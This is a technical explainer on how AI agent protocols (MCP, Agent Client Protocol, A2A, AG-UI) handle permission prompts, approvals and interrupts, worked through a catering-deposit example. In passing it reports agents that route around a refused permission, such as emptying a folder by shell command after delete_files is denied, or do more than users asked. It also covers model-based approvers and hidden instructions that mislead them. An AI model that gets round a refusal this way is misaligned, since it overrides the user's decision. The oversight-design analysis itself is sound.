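Hosts rarely rely on annotations alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. Deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then pass low-risk actions, and the user decides on the rest. Hosts can use annotations in the allow rules. According to the annotations post, by March 2026 annotations were most often used to decide when to prompt, but no MCP client displayed them in the prompt. The closest product feature to filtering by annotation was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

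Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two older ways to avoid these prompts. Users could turn on a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions, or disable all permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

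GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let the user grant permission once, or for a session or longer. Longer permission saves clicks, but the user gives it before seeing the later actions it will cover. If the manager allows `delete_files` for the whole session in order to delete three old menus, the same permission may cover deleting `supplier-contract.pdf` an hour later. Copilot CLI also has a mode that skips all approvals.

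PegasusAI Studio, a platform for running scientific workflows with coding agents, bases its consent rules largely on where a change happens (*PegasusAI Studio*, 2026). Agents may read freely and may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt. Every workflow submission needs approval, and so does every write elsewhere in the home directory, since a change to the agent's own configuration could loosen its permissions. The host can check a file's location itself, so the location rule does not depend on a server's description of its own tool.

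When a model approves tool calls, its decisions depend on the information it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a research design in which the approving model receives the user's task, the session history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects. The model checks whether the command fits the authorized goal, touches credentials, weakens security controls or sets something up to run later, then returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason. It is instructed not to obey text inside files or outputs. After a BLOCK, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative instead of trying the same operation through a different command.

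That last instruction addresses a weakness of human refusals too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies permission. This helps if the user objected to one file or command, but feels like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea. If a manager refuses `delete_files`, the agent may still empty the folder with a shell command unless the host also restricts shell commands.

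### The Agent Client Protocol's permission request

In the Agent Client Protocol, the coding agent asks for permission and the editor displays the request. In version 1, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_42",
    "toolCall": { "toolCallId": "call_9", "title": "Delete three menus" },
    "options": [
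      { "optionId": "a", "name": "Allow", "kind": "allow_once" },
      { "optionId": "b", "name": "Always allow", "kind": "allow_always" },
      { "optionId": "c", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" },
      { "optionId": "d", "name": "Always reject", "kind": "reject_always" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The editor returns the identifier of the chosen option, or the outcome `cancelled` if the user stops the agent's turn. The editor uses the four kinds to decide how to present each option, while the agent chooses which options to offer and what to call them. An agent could therefore add "Delete only December and February" as a further `allow_once` option, but the user cannot write in a correction the agent did not anticipate.

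The two "always" kinds mean that the choice should be remembered, but the message has no field for its scope. "Always allow" could cover these three files, every deletion or every call to the tool, so the user has to rely on the option's wording. The editor may also answer automatically according to the user's settings. Version 1 lets the agent decide whether to send the request, so an editor cannot guarantee a prompt for an action that the agent performs on its own.

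### How good are the labels on public servers?

Many public tools have no annotations. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contacted every remote server in the official MCP registry and asked for its list of tools. They received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, and 26.0% of the tools had no annotations. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all with all four annotation fields set. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

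Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 packages for servers that users install on their own machines. Of these, 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Among the servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so a host tested only against popular servers will seem to ask fewer needless questions than it does in ordinary use.

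Neither study ran the tools to check whether their labels matched their behavior, and there seems to be no published measurement of how many labels are wrong. Indirect evidence suggests that more tools are destructive than are labeled as such. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people examined the tools in 40 randomly chosen code repositories and classified 319 of 1,519 (21%) as destructive. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, only 3.1% of tools carried a meaningful destructive label. The samples differ, and an unlabeled tool counts as destructive by default, so the gap is not an error rate. Some of the gap may also come from reasonable disagreement about what counts as destructive. In a separate check of 60 tools, all five disputes about destructiveness concerned actions that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

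Developers can mislabel tools by accident. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which compared written tool descriptions with code, notes that mismatches may come from ordinary documentation drift. A developer who adds a write operation to a read-only tool can also forget to change its annotation.

An invented example shows how missing and wrong labels affect the user differently. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, of which 60 write data, and the host asks about every call to a tool not labeled read-only. If 5% of the writes go to tools mislabeled as read-only, the numbers are:

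`prompts = 60 × 0.95 = 57`

`unprompted writes = 60 × 0.05 = 3`

The other 140 calls are reads and run without a prompt. Suppose that 47% of those reads go to unlabeled tools, which is close to the share in the census when its largest publisher is excluded. A host that follows the cautious defaults will add about 66 prompts, for a total of 123. The missing labels give the user more prompts to review, but the three writes wrongly labeled as reads still run without one. If the host asked about all 200 calls, the user would have to notice those three among 197 other prompts. The harm depends on what the writes do, since three edits to a draft menu are a nuisance and three deposits cost 600 euros.

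### Do people pay attention to the prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, and a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approve.

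Users also turn prompts off as they gain experience. An Anthropic study from February 2026 covered interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributed the trend to growing trust but cautioned that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

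In the same study, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, so experienced users were apparently not just paying less attention. Some may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the overall work, intervening when it went wrong. This supervision suits coding, where a developer can often restore an earlier version, but it is of little use once a deposit has left the account.

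*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and uninformative prompts in 31. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm, because they do not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

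### Fewer prompts or mandatory ones?

Supporters of fewer prompts can point out that a mandatory prompt does not guarantee that the user pays attention, and that too many prompts drive people to disable them all. Anthropic found that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and reported that auto mode users on its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The safety comparison is more relevant, though it comes from the company that sells the product. The productivity figure is weaker evidence because teams that adopted auto mode may already have differed from the others.

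The argument for mandatory prompts is that automated approval can miss errors. A server may mislabel its tool, hidden instructions may mislead the approving model, and an allow-list may cover an action its author never considered. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the users had asked. A rule that checks only permissions would allow every one of those steps, while a person who saw them might notice that the agent was going beyond the request.

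*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several prompting policies in a simulation where each prompt made the next approval more likely. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue effect, so the simulation cannot identify the best one for real users. A more robust lesson is that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. With simulated approvers, the tested systems completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, so keeping the number of prompts low is at least feasible.

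The evidence favors mandatory prompts for a narrow class of actions, mainly those that are consequential and hard to undo. Where possible, the host should identify these actions from facts it can check itself, such as an amount, a recipient or a file path, and leave routine work to a sandbox and automatic rules. Under this policy, the office manager would be asked to confirm the permanent deletion of the menus but not a calendar lookup. The deposit should also require a prompt, but the assistant's host cannot raise one by watching its own tool calls, because the catering agent makes the payment call. The first consent check on that call happens under the catering company's rules, and the manager will be asked only if the catering agent passes a question back.

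## How does an A2A agent pause a task for an answer or an approval?

The catering agent can pass the deposit question back to the assistant by pausing the task. An A2A agent keeps the task open under an identifier, marks it as waiting, and continues when the answer arrives. In MCP, by contrast, a server that needs an answer ends the call, and the client calls again.

### Tasks and their states

An A2A client starts by sending an agent a message. The agent can answer a simple request with a single message, or it can create a task. Each task has a status and an identifier that the agent generates. It can also hold results, earlier messages, and a context identifier that groups it with other tasks from the same conversation. The status gives the task's state and can include a message, which a paused agent uses to ask its question.

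Ghumare groups the states in version 1.0 by what can happen next:

| Group | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted, working | Wait, or ask the agent to cancel |
| Interrupted | input-required, auth-required | Respond, after which the same task can continue |
| Terminal | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Start a new task |

A ninth value covers an unknown state. On the wire the names are longer, as in `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`.

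The agent's choice of state affects what the user has to do next. If the catering agent lacks a headcount and marks the order as failed, the manager has to place the order again, because failed is a terminal state and the task accepts no further messages. If the agent marks it as input-required, the manager only has to supply the number. The rejected state, which is easy to misread, means that the agent refused the work. No state records a user's refusal, such as refusing a deposit.

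By default, a client's call returns once the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, so the assistant receives questions as promptly as results. A pause can last for days. Neither the task nor its status has a field for a deadline, so the manager will not know how long the caterer will hold Friday's slot unless the catering agent includes that in its message.

### Booking a flight

Section 6.3 of the specification from A2A illustrates a pause with a flight booking. A client sends the message "Book me a flight", and the agent creates a task. The agent has no route to search for, so it returns the task in the input-required state. In shortened form, the response looks like this:

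```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "flight-1",
    "status": {
      "message": {
        "parts": [{ "text": "Where would you like to fly from and to?" }],
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT"
      },
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED"
    }
  }
}
```

The client's reply has a new message identifier but the same task identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "taskId": "flight-1",
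    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "From San Francisco to New York" }]
  }
}
```

The agent uses the task identifier to add the route to the booking it has already begun. Without it, the agent could treat the reply as a new request. A client may also send the context identifier, and the agent must reject the message if the task does not belong to that context. The role `ROLE_USER` means only that the message came from the client, whether or not a person wrote it.

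The question and the answer are ordinary messages, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. Input-required has no equivalent of MCP's form fields or its accept, decline and cancel actions. Because replies have no fixed format, corrections are easy. If the catering agent asks whether to order for thirty people, the manager can reply "yes, but for 24, and nothing with nuts". However, the agent then has to interpret the sentence, probably with a language model, while an MCP server would read a number from a named field. The agent could mistake a conditional reply such as "fine, if it's refundable" for unconditional approval.

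An A2A reply also carries only the task's identifier, not the question's, whereas MCP gives each answer the same key as its question. Suppose the catering agent asks whether to go ahead at 14 euros a head, then replaces the question because its supplier has raised the price to 19. If the manager had just typed "yes" to the first question, the reply could arrive after the change and be taken as agreement to 19 euros. A developer can prevent this by putting a question number in the message's metadata, but the core protocol doesn't require one.

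The protocol does not guarantee a record of the exchange either. The agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and section 3.7 forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. A client that loses its connection can fetch the task and read its current status, but once that status changes, the headcount question and the manager's answer may both be missing from the history. The assistant should therefore keep its own copy of anything the manager and the caterer might later dispute.

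### When the agent needs permission

Section 7.6 of the specification uses auth-required for authorization, which includes both an agent that needs an access token to call another service and one that needs a person's approval before a destructive action. The short definition in the specification's list of states is misleading because it describes a need for authentication, which normally means proving who someone is. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page repeats that wording. A developer who read only the short definition might show the manager a sign-in screen when the catering agent is asking for permission to pay.

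The auth-required state is a fallback, since an agent may have other ways to get permission, such as messaging a person directly. To use it, the agent must already be tracking the work as a task. The agent changes the task's state to auth-required and includes a status message explaining what authorization it needs. It may omit the explanation only if the two sides have settled the details some other way.

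The agent must then arrange to receive the credential, the specification's word for whatever represents the approval. By default the credential travels "out of band", meaning outside the A2A messages. For the deposit, the manager might approve the charge on the payment provider's own website. If the approval traveled in A2A messages instead, the assistant and the catering agent would both handle it, and either could copy it. Two sides can still agree to send credentials in messages. Section 7.6.3 then recommends that only the agent that made the request be able to use the credential, and that sensitive credentials be encrypted so that only this agent can read them.

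This default reverses an older one. In the A2A Protocol documentation from May 2025, the client obtained the new credentials and sent them to the agent in a later message.

When the assistant receives a task in auth-required, section 7.6.2 gives it several options:

- It can negotiate, correct or reject the request by sending a message to the task.
- It can contact another person, agent or service that is able to give the authorization.
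- It can supply the authorization itself.
- If it is an A2A agent working on a task for someone else, it can pause that task too and pass the request to its own client.

The first option may not be available, because agents "SHOULD" accept messages while they wait for authorization but aren't required to. If an agent doesn't accept them, the manager can approve the deposit but not dispute it. The other options don't guarantee that the manager is involved. If the assistant had standing permission to use the company card, it could authorize the 200 euros without displaying anything.

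Once the credential arrives, the agent may continue without waiting for a message from the client, so the assistant may get no notice that work has resumed. The specification recommends that the agent keep any open connection alive and that the client arrange to receive updates.

### A chain of paused tasks

Suppose the payment provider runs an A2A agent instead of an MCP tool. The lunch order now involves two tasks, one that the assistant gave to the catering agent and one that the catering agent gave to the payment agent.

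| Event | Catering agent's task | Payment agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| The catering agent requests the payment | working | working |
| The payment agent needs approval for the deposit | working | auth-required |
| The catering agent passes the request up | auth-required | auth-required |
| The manager approves on the provider's website | auth-required | working |
| The payment goes through | working | completed |
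| The caterer confirms the order | completed | completed |

The chain ends at the assistant, which has no A2A client above it and must decide whether to show the request to the manager. With more agents in between, more tasks would pause in the same way.

The fourth row could confuse the manager because the catering agent's task still shows auth-required after the manager has approved the deposit. The approval went directly to the payment agent, and the catering agent may not receive notice of it until the next update. If the screen still shows the approval request, the manager may go back to the website and pay again.

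AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, describes a similar chain. An on-call engineer asks an agent to find out why a checkout page is slow and to fix it if that is safe. The agent delegates to a specialist agent, which finds that it has to restart the payment service. Both tasks pause, and the engineer sees the request to restart that one named service next to the original goal. AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to see both the request and the goal. The manager likewise needs to know that the 200 euros are for Friday's lunch, which the assistant knows, and that the caterer will not return them, which only an agent further down the chain may know.

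The agents that relay the request determine whether those details reach the manager. A2A requires the payment agent to explain what it needs, but only recommends that an agent passing the request up do the same. The catering agent does not have to repeat the original explanation word for word or say which company first asked. It could receive "Approve a nonrefundable deposit of 200 euros" and send on "Payment requires confirmation".

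The specification describes this relay only for auth-required. An agent can pass on a question about allergies by setting its own task to input-required, but the section on multi-turn conversations gives no rules for doing so.

### What does an approval permit?

Version 1.0 defines in-task authorization in sections 7.6.1 to 7.6.3. The current working draft adds section 7.6.4, which AGNTCY quotes and which says agents must not treat the change to auth-required, "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation". A careless developer could break this rule. For example, the payment agent's code might treat a charge as approved because the task paused for authorization and then resumed, when the task could have resumed because the manager sent a question about refunds.

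A credential an agent obtains during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task. If the manager approves the deposit and the caterer then adds a 60-euro delivery fee, the payment agent can't assume the first approval covers the fee.

These rules say what an approval does not mean. Section 7.6.4 leaves its positive meaning to the agent's developers, to whoever issues the credential, or to an extension. In particular, A2A doesn't define:

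- **Scope.** The manager may have approved one charge of 200 euros, or any charges for the order up to that amount.
- **Duration.** The approval may last for an hour or until the lunch on Friday.
- **Revocation.** The manager may change their mind before the provider charges the card. Asking to cancel the task may stop the work, but the protocol doesn't say whether this also withdraws a credential that the payment agent already has.

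A2A also has no standard field for the operation a client wants performed. An agent's public description, called its Agent Card, lists its skills and can state what authorization each one requires. But a message to the agent doesn't name a skill, so the agent has to infer the request from the text. The manager's employer might require approval for payments over 100 euros. Software can enforce that rule at an MCP hop by checking the tool's name and the amount in its arguments, but at an A2A hop it would have to interpret the message's text.

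AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. If the assistant declared that it wanted food ordered and nothing paid in advance, the catering agent would have to stop or request authorization before arranging a deposit. Under the proposal, a declaration may only narrow what the client could already do, so that a client can't gain permissions just by declaring them. No one has registered this extension, and AGNTCY presents its format as an illustration.

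### Agents that keep their workings private

Part of the difficulty arises because A2A is designed to hide an agent's tools and plans from its client. Section 1.2 of the specification lists this "opaque execution" among the protocol's guiding principles.

Vendors gain a lot from this opacity. The A2A Protocol README presents it as a way to improve security and protect intellectual property. The caterer can keep its supplier prices and how it plans menus private, and it can switch payment providers without asking the assistant's developer to change any code. Competing companies would probably be slow to connect their agents if doing so exposed their internal systems.

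The person who has to judge a request may lack the information to do so. The manager may see that the catering agent is asking for 200 euros, but not whether it compared other menus or whether a payment option without a deposit was available. Eon, a cloud data company, met a related problem when it moved three specialist agents in its own assistant behind A2A. Its engineers write in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check an answer. They would still choose A2A. Eon built these agents itself, so it was in a better position than the office manager to add the missing information.

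Signed Agent Cards help with part of the problem, because the assistant can check the signature on the catering agent's card before it displays the company's name. However, Ghumare points out that a signature protects the card's contents but doesn't show whether its owner deserves trust. The check also covers only the catering agent, so it doesn't identify a payment provider further along the chain.

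The caterer can disclose the deposit's amount, payee and refund terms and still keep its agent opaque, because these details describe what will happen to the manager's money, not how the agent plans or which tools it uses. However, A2A requires an explanation without specifying what it must contain, so a vendor can comply with a vague sentence.

### Presenting a credential from a wallet

The A2A project hosts an experimental extension that standardizes one way to respond to auth-required. It uses verifiable credentials, which are claims about a person, digitally signed by an issuer such as an employer or a government. The person keeps the credentials in a digital wallet, and whoever needs to check them can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. The extension relies on OpenID for Verifiable Presentations (OID4VP), a standard for requesting credentials from wallets and returning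 them.

A2A agents commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to a service. An OAuth token can show that an agent may read a list of tasks, but it does not easily show that the agent is a licensed financial adviser. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason its engineers developed the extension, which lets an agent ask for a credential that a government or professional body has already issued when a task needs one.

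In the lunch order, the payment provider might want proof that the manager is allowed to spend company money, and the employer might have issued a credential to that effect. If the assistant dealt with the payment agent directly, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The payment agent declares in its Agent Card that it supports the extension.
2. When it needs the proof, it sets the task to auth-required and attaches an authorization request to its message. The request identifies the verifier and links to the details.
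3. The assistant passes the request to the wallet on the manager's phone.
4. The wallet asks the manager for consent.
5. The wallet signs a response and sends it directly to the payment provider's verifier.
6. If the signature and the claims are valid, the payment agent resumes the task.

The wallet replies to the verifier, so the assistant never handles the credential. The catering agent wouldn't handle it either if it relayed the request, though it would have to copy the attached data into its own message. The wallet could also use the verifier's identifier to show the manager that the request came from the payment provider, which the catering agent's wording might not make clear.

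DSR Corporation describes the signed response as an audit trail of which credential someone presented for which task. This is useful, but the employer's credential proves only that the manager may spend company money, not that the manager agreed to pay this caterer 200 euros. A developer could partly address this by adding the payment's details to the request, since OID4VP can carry transaction data for the user to approve.

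The manager may not take part at all. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Shcherbakov, 2026) describes two ways to use the extension. In one, the agent pauses and a person approves the request in a wallet. In the other, the person signs a delegation in advance, and the agent later presents it without human involvement. The diagram of the exchange labels the consent step "auto or human". Advance delegation suits frequent small purchases, but a valid response does not by itself show that anyone looked at this particular deposit.

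A2A Protocol's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) labels the extension's first version a draft and warns that breaking changes are possible. The project created the repository in May 2026. DSR Corporation points to two open-source implementations, and Shcherbakov's slides demonstrate a user confirming a request on a phone, after which the agent finishes the task. The extension needs to mature further and win a vote of A2A's technical steering committee before it becomes official.

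### Should A2A define authorization itself?

A general protocol has to serve very different approvals, such as a deposit that involves an amount and a payee, or a change to a medical record that involves a patient and a clinician. One format for all of them might be too vague to be useful. Established security standards such as OAuth also exist, and *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes applying them to agents instead of defining new protocols.

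Changes to the core are also slow. The official JavaScript library reached general availability for version 1.0 four months after the specification froze, according to Ghumare. A few companies can test a format as an extension and abandon it if it fails.

However, *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) argues that OAuth's usual permission labels can't express what agents need, because the risk of an action depends on the task and a person may not be present to approve it. Both this document and the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues are IETF Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit, so neither has the authority of a standard.

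Existing implementations of auth-required differ considerably. In Corti's *Task lifecycle* documentation, the agent closes its stream of updates when a task needs authorization, although the specification recommends keeping the stream open. One of Corti's two interfaces also reports such a task as failed, so a client using that interface cannot tell that the task is paused. The agent framework AG2 raises an error, and developers are expected to apply the credentials and retry. In another toolkit, described in coding-crashkurse's *Task lifecycle*, the user sends credentials in a follow-up message, as in the 2025 rules. The library a2a-rust defines its own fields for a web address, authentication type, requested permissions and an explanation.

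Only some of these examples support expanding the specification. Version 1.0 already covers Corti's differences, since it also requires an agent's interfaces to return equivalent results. Better conformance testing would address those differences more directly than new rules. The extra fields in a2a-rust are stronger evidence for a common format, because its developers had to invent a structure that A2A doesn't provide. A handful of products is also too small a sample to show how often such differences make approvals fail.

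AGNTCY concludes that developers should define the meaning of an authorization once, in an open standard, instead of separately in each deployment. It builds identity software that would benefit from such a standard, but its argument is sound for information that has to pass between companies. The manager's employer can decide whether a 200-euro payment needs approval, so A2A doesn't need to set that threshold. But the employer can apply its rule only if the caterer's agent sends the amount in a form the assistant can read.

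A simple shared format would therefore be enough for the deposit. It could state who first asked, what they want to do, whether the action can be undone and when the permission expires, with free text for everything else. Each company would keep control of its own approval rules. An optional extension is a sensible place to test the format, although it would help the manager only once every agent along the chain supported it.

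## What does the AG-UI event stream show the user, and how does the user answer?

The catering agent's reports and questions reach the office manager through the assistant's agent, which sends them to the application on the manager's screen. AG-UI covers this last hop. In each run, the application sends the agent one request, called the run input, and the agent can reply with events of 31 types, which AG-UI groups into eight families.

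The specification was a draft until September 30, 2026, when CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0* announced the stable version. A draft of version 1.1 is now in progress, but no official library implements it yet.

### One run, event by event

Suppose the manager asks the assistant what Friday's lunch would cost. With most fields left out, the run could look like this:

```
RUN_STARTED          run-1
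STEP_STARTED         "Get a quote"
TOOL_CALL_START      request_quote
TOOL_CALL_ARGS       {"date": "2026-12-11", "people": 30}
TOOL_CALL_END
TOOL_CALL_RESULT     "14 euros a head"
STEP_FINISHED        "Get a quote"
STATE_SNAPSHOT       {"headcount": 30, "total": 420}
TEXT_MESSAGE_CHUNK   "Lunch for 30 would cost 420 euros."
RUN_FINISHED         success
```

The official order of events is the order in which they arrive. Timestamps are optional, and an application must not use them to sort events. A saved stream therefore shows the order of events, but it may not show when they happened unless the host also records arrival times.

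Only the events that open and close a run are required. An agent sends events from the other families when it has something to report, as the table shows.

| Family | What the user can learn | What the agent may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and steps | That work has begun, what stage it has reached and how it ended | All the steps |
| Text messages | Whatever the agent writes to the user | Any text |
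| Tool calls | Each tool's name, arguments and result | Any call it makes on its own servers |
| State | The job's current data, such as the headcount | Any data it does not share |
| Reasoning | A summary or part of the model's reasoning | The full reasoning, or all of it |
| Activity | Structured progress, such as a plan or a search | The whole family |
| Subagents | Which delegated run produced an event | The notices that a subagent has started or finished |
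| Passthrough | Events from other systems, or ones the developer invented | The whole family |

Tool call events are the most useful family for checking exactly what an agent is doing. AG-UI's *Events* describes how the arguments arrive in fragments, which the application joins together. The manager could therefore notice a wrong date before the agent has finished writing the call. `TOOL_CALL_END` means only that the arguments are complete, and the tool itself may still be running.

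Tool failures are also easy to miss. In version 1.0, a streamed tool result has no error field, so an application has to find the failure in the result's text or wait for a later copy of the conversation that marks it. The 1.1 draft adds the field, but according to AG-UI's changelog, a missing error does not prove success.

Reasoning events usually don't show the user the agent's full reasoning. An agent can send a readable summary and attach the model's underlying reasoning in encrypted form. The application stores the encrypted text and returns it on later runs, but only the agent's side can read it. If the manager later wants to know why the agent ordered from this caterer, the answer may be in the encrypted text, which neither the manager nor the host's developer can read.

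A run can end successfully before the task is finished. Some tools run inside the application, and a developer could write one that asks the manager to pick a menu. When an agent calls such a tool, the run ends as a success, and the manager's choice goes back with the next run's messages. The agent may list the unanswered calls in the closing event, but it does not have to. A host that displayed "Order complete" after every successful run would sometimes do so while the agent was still waiting for the manager. The agent can also send an error after reporting success, if a failure is discovered late.

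### State that both sides can change

Shared state is a set of data that the agent and the application both read and write. The agent first sends the whole set as a snapshot, then sends only the changes, in a standard format called JSON Patch. If four people drop out and the agent recalculates the price, it can send:

```json
[
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/headcount", "value": 26 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/total", "value": 364 }
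]
```

The application must apply these patches in order, because each one builds on the result of the previous one. If it misses one, the manager could see 26 people next to the old total of 420 euros. If the application detects such a mismatch, it can request a new snapshot, which replaces its copy of the state.

A display built from shared state is easier for the manager to check than a long chat because the current headcount is always in the same place. It also reveals some misunderstandings before any money is spent. For example, if the screen shows 30 and the manager knows the headcount is 26, the manager can see that the agent has the wrong number.

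The manager's changes take longer to arrive than the agent's. According to AG-UI's draft rules on event patterns, the application communicates only once per run, when it sends the run input. If the manager corrects the headcount on the screen while the agent is working, the agent doesn't receive the correction until the next run.

### Ending a run with a question

The same restriction is why an agent that needs an approval ends its run with an interrupt instead of waiting for the answer. AG-UI's *Interrupts* sets out the exchange:

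1. The agent sends snapshots of the state and the messages, containing everything the next run will need.
2. It sends `RUN_FINISHED` with the outcome `interrupt` and a list of one or more questions.
3. The application shows the questions to the manager.
4. The application sends a new run input with the same thread identifier, a new run identifier and a `resume` list of answers.
5. The agent picks up the work in the new run.

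The snapshots matter because agents resume in different ways. Some restore a suspended program from a checkpoint, while others rebuild the job from the messages and state. The manager should see the same behavior from both.

Every interrupt needs an `id`, which the answer repeats, and a `reason`. The guide suggests three standard reasons: a tool call that needs a decision, a request for structured input and a free-standing confirmation. Developers can add their own, and an application that does not recognize a reason must still display the question. The other fields are optional:

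- `message` is the question in words.
- `toolCallId` connects the question to a tool call that the agent has proposed.
- `responseSchema` describes the shape of the answer, so that the application can build a form for it.
- `expiresAt` gives a deadline.
- `metadata` holds anything else, such as a framework's checkpoint number.

None of these fields gives the name of the company that first asked. If the question came from a subagent, the agent can attach that subagent's run identifier, but this is an arbitrary string, not a name. For the manager to learn that the payment provider wants the deposit, the catering agent must pass this information on, and the assistant's agent must put it in the message or the metadata.

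Each answer has a status of `resolved` or `cancelled`. `resolved` means that the user responded, and a separate payload contains the response. A refusal is therefore a resolved answer containing `approved: false`, so a program that checks only the status can mistake it for approval. The same mistake can happen with an MCP form submitted with its box unchecked.

### Several questions, deadlines and repeated answers

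An agent can ask several questions at once. In one of AG-UI's examples, an agent wants to send three emails, and the user approves two and cancels the third. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, from the September draft of 1.0, requires the reply to contain an entry for every question, even those the user abandons. A reply that leaves one out never starts a run.

This keeps the agent from treating the manager's silence as consent, but it makes unrelated decisions wait for each other. Suppose the agent asks the manager to confirm the menu and a colleague in finance to approve the deposit. If the manager answers at 10:05 and the colleague at 15:00, the agent can't proceed with the menu for almost five hours. The manager could cancel the deposit question to let the agent proceed, but the agent would then have to ask about the deposit again.

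While the agent's questions are open, every new input on that thread must include answers to them. A manager who wants to ask "is the deposit refundable?" before deciding therefore can't just type it into the chat. The application would have to mark the approval as cancelled and send the question with it, unless the agent's developer included a comment field in the form. An A2A agent that accepts messages while it waits for authorization handles this better, because the manager can ask about the deposit without cancelling the request.

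AG-UI's `expiresAt` field sets a deadline for an answer, whereas A2A has no field for how long an agent will wait. The application could use it to show that the caterer will hold Friday's slot until noon on Thursday. AG-UI's guide forbids applications to submit an answer after the deadline. Because open questions also block new input, the thread could get stuck, with the manager unable to answer the expired question or move past it. The September draft prevents this by requiring the application to cancel an expired question, which it can no longer resolve, so that the conversation can continue.

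MCP leaves it to each server to prevent a repeated approval from charging the deposit twice. AG-UI's guide requires agents to prevent this, so they have to record which interrupts they have already acted on. The rule covers only identical answers. If the manager approves on a laptop while a colleague refuses on a phone, the agent's developer has to decide which answer counts.

Some implementations don't keep such a record. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications, offers a mode in which the server stores nothing and works out the open questions from the history the client submits. TanStack warns that this mode doesn't protect against replays or guarantee that an action happens exactly once. That is tolerable for choosing a menu, but not for taking a deposit.

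### Editing an email before it goes out

AG-UI's main example of a correction is an email that the user edits while approving it. In the lunch order, the assistant's agent might draft an email to the caterer and propose the tool call `send_email` with these arguments:

```json
{
  "to": "orders@caterer.example",
  "subject": "Friday lunch",
  "body": "Please deliver lunch for 30 at noon."
}
```

Before sending anything, the agent ends the run:

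```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "lunch",
  "runId": "run-5",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [{
      "id": "ask-1",
      "reason": "tool_call",
      "toolCallId": "mail-1",
      "message": "Email the caterer? You may change the text.",
      "expiresAt": "2026-12-10T12:00:00Z",
      "responseSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["approved"],
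        "properties": {
          "approved": { "type": "boolean" },
          "editedArgs": { "type": "object" }
        }
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The presence of `editedArgs` in the schema tells the application that it may offer editing. Six colleagues have dropped out and one has an allergy, so the manager changes the body and approves. The application then starts the next run, whose input also carries the messages and state, omitted here:

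```json
{
  "threadId": "lunch",
  "runId": "run-6",
  "resume": [{
    "interruptId": "ask-1",
    "status": "resolved",
    "payload": {
      "approved": true,
      "editedArgs": {
        "to": "orders@caterer.example",
        "subject": "Friday lunch",
        "body": "Please deliver lunch for 24 at noon. No nuts."
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

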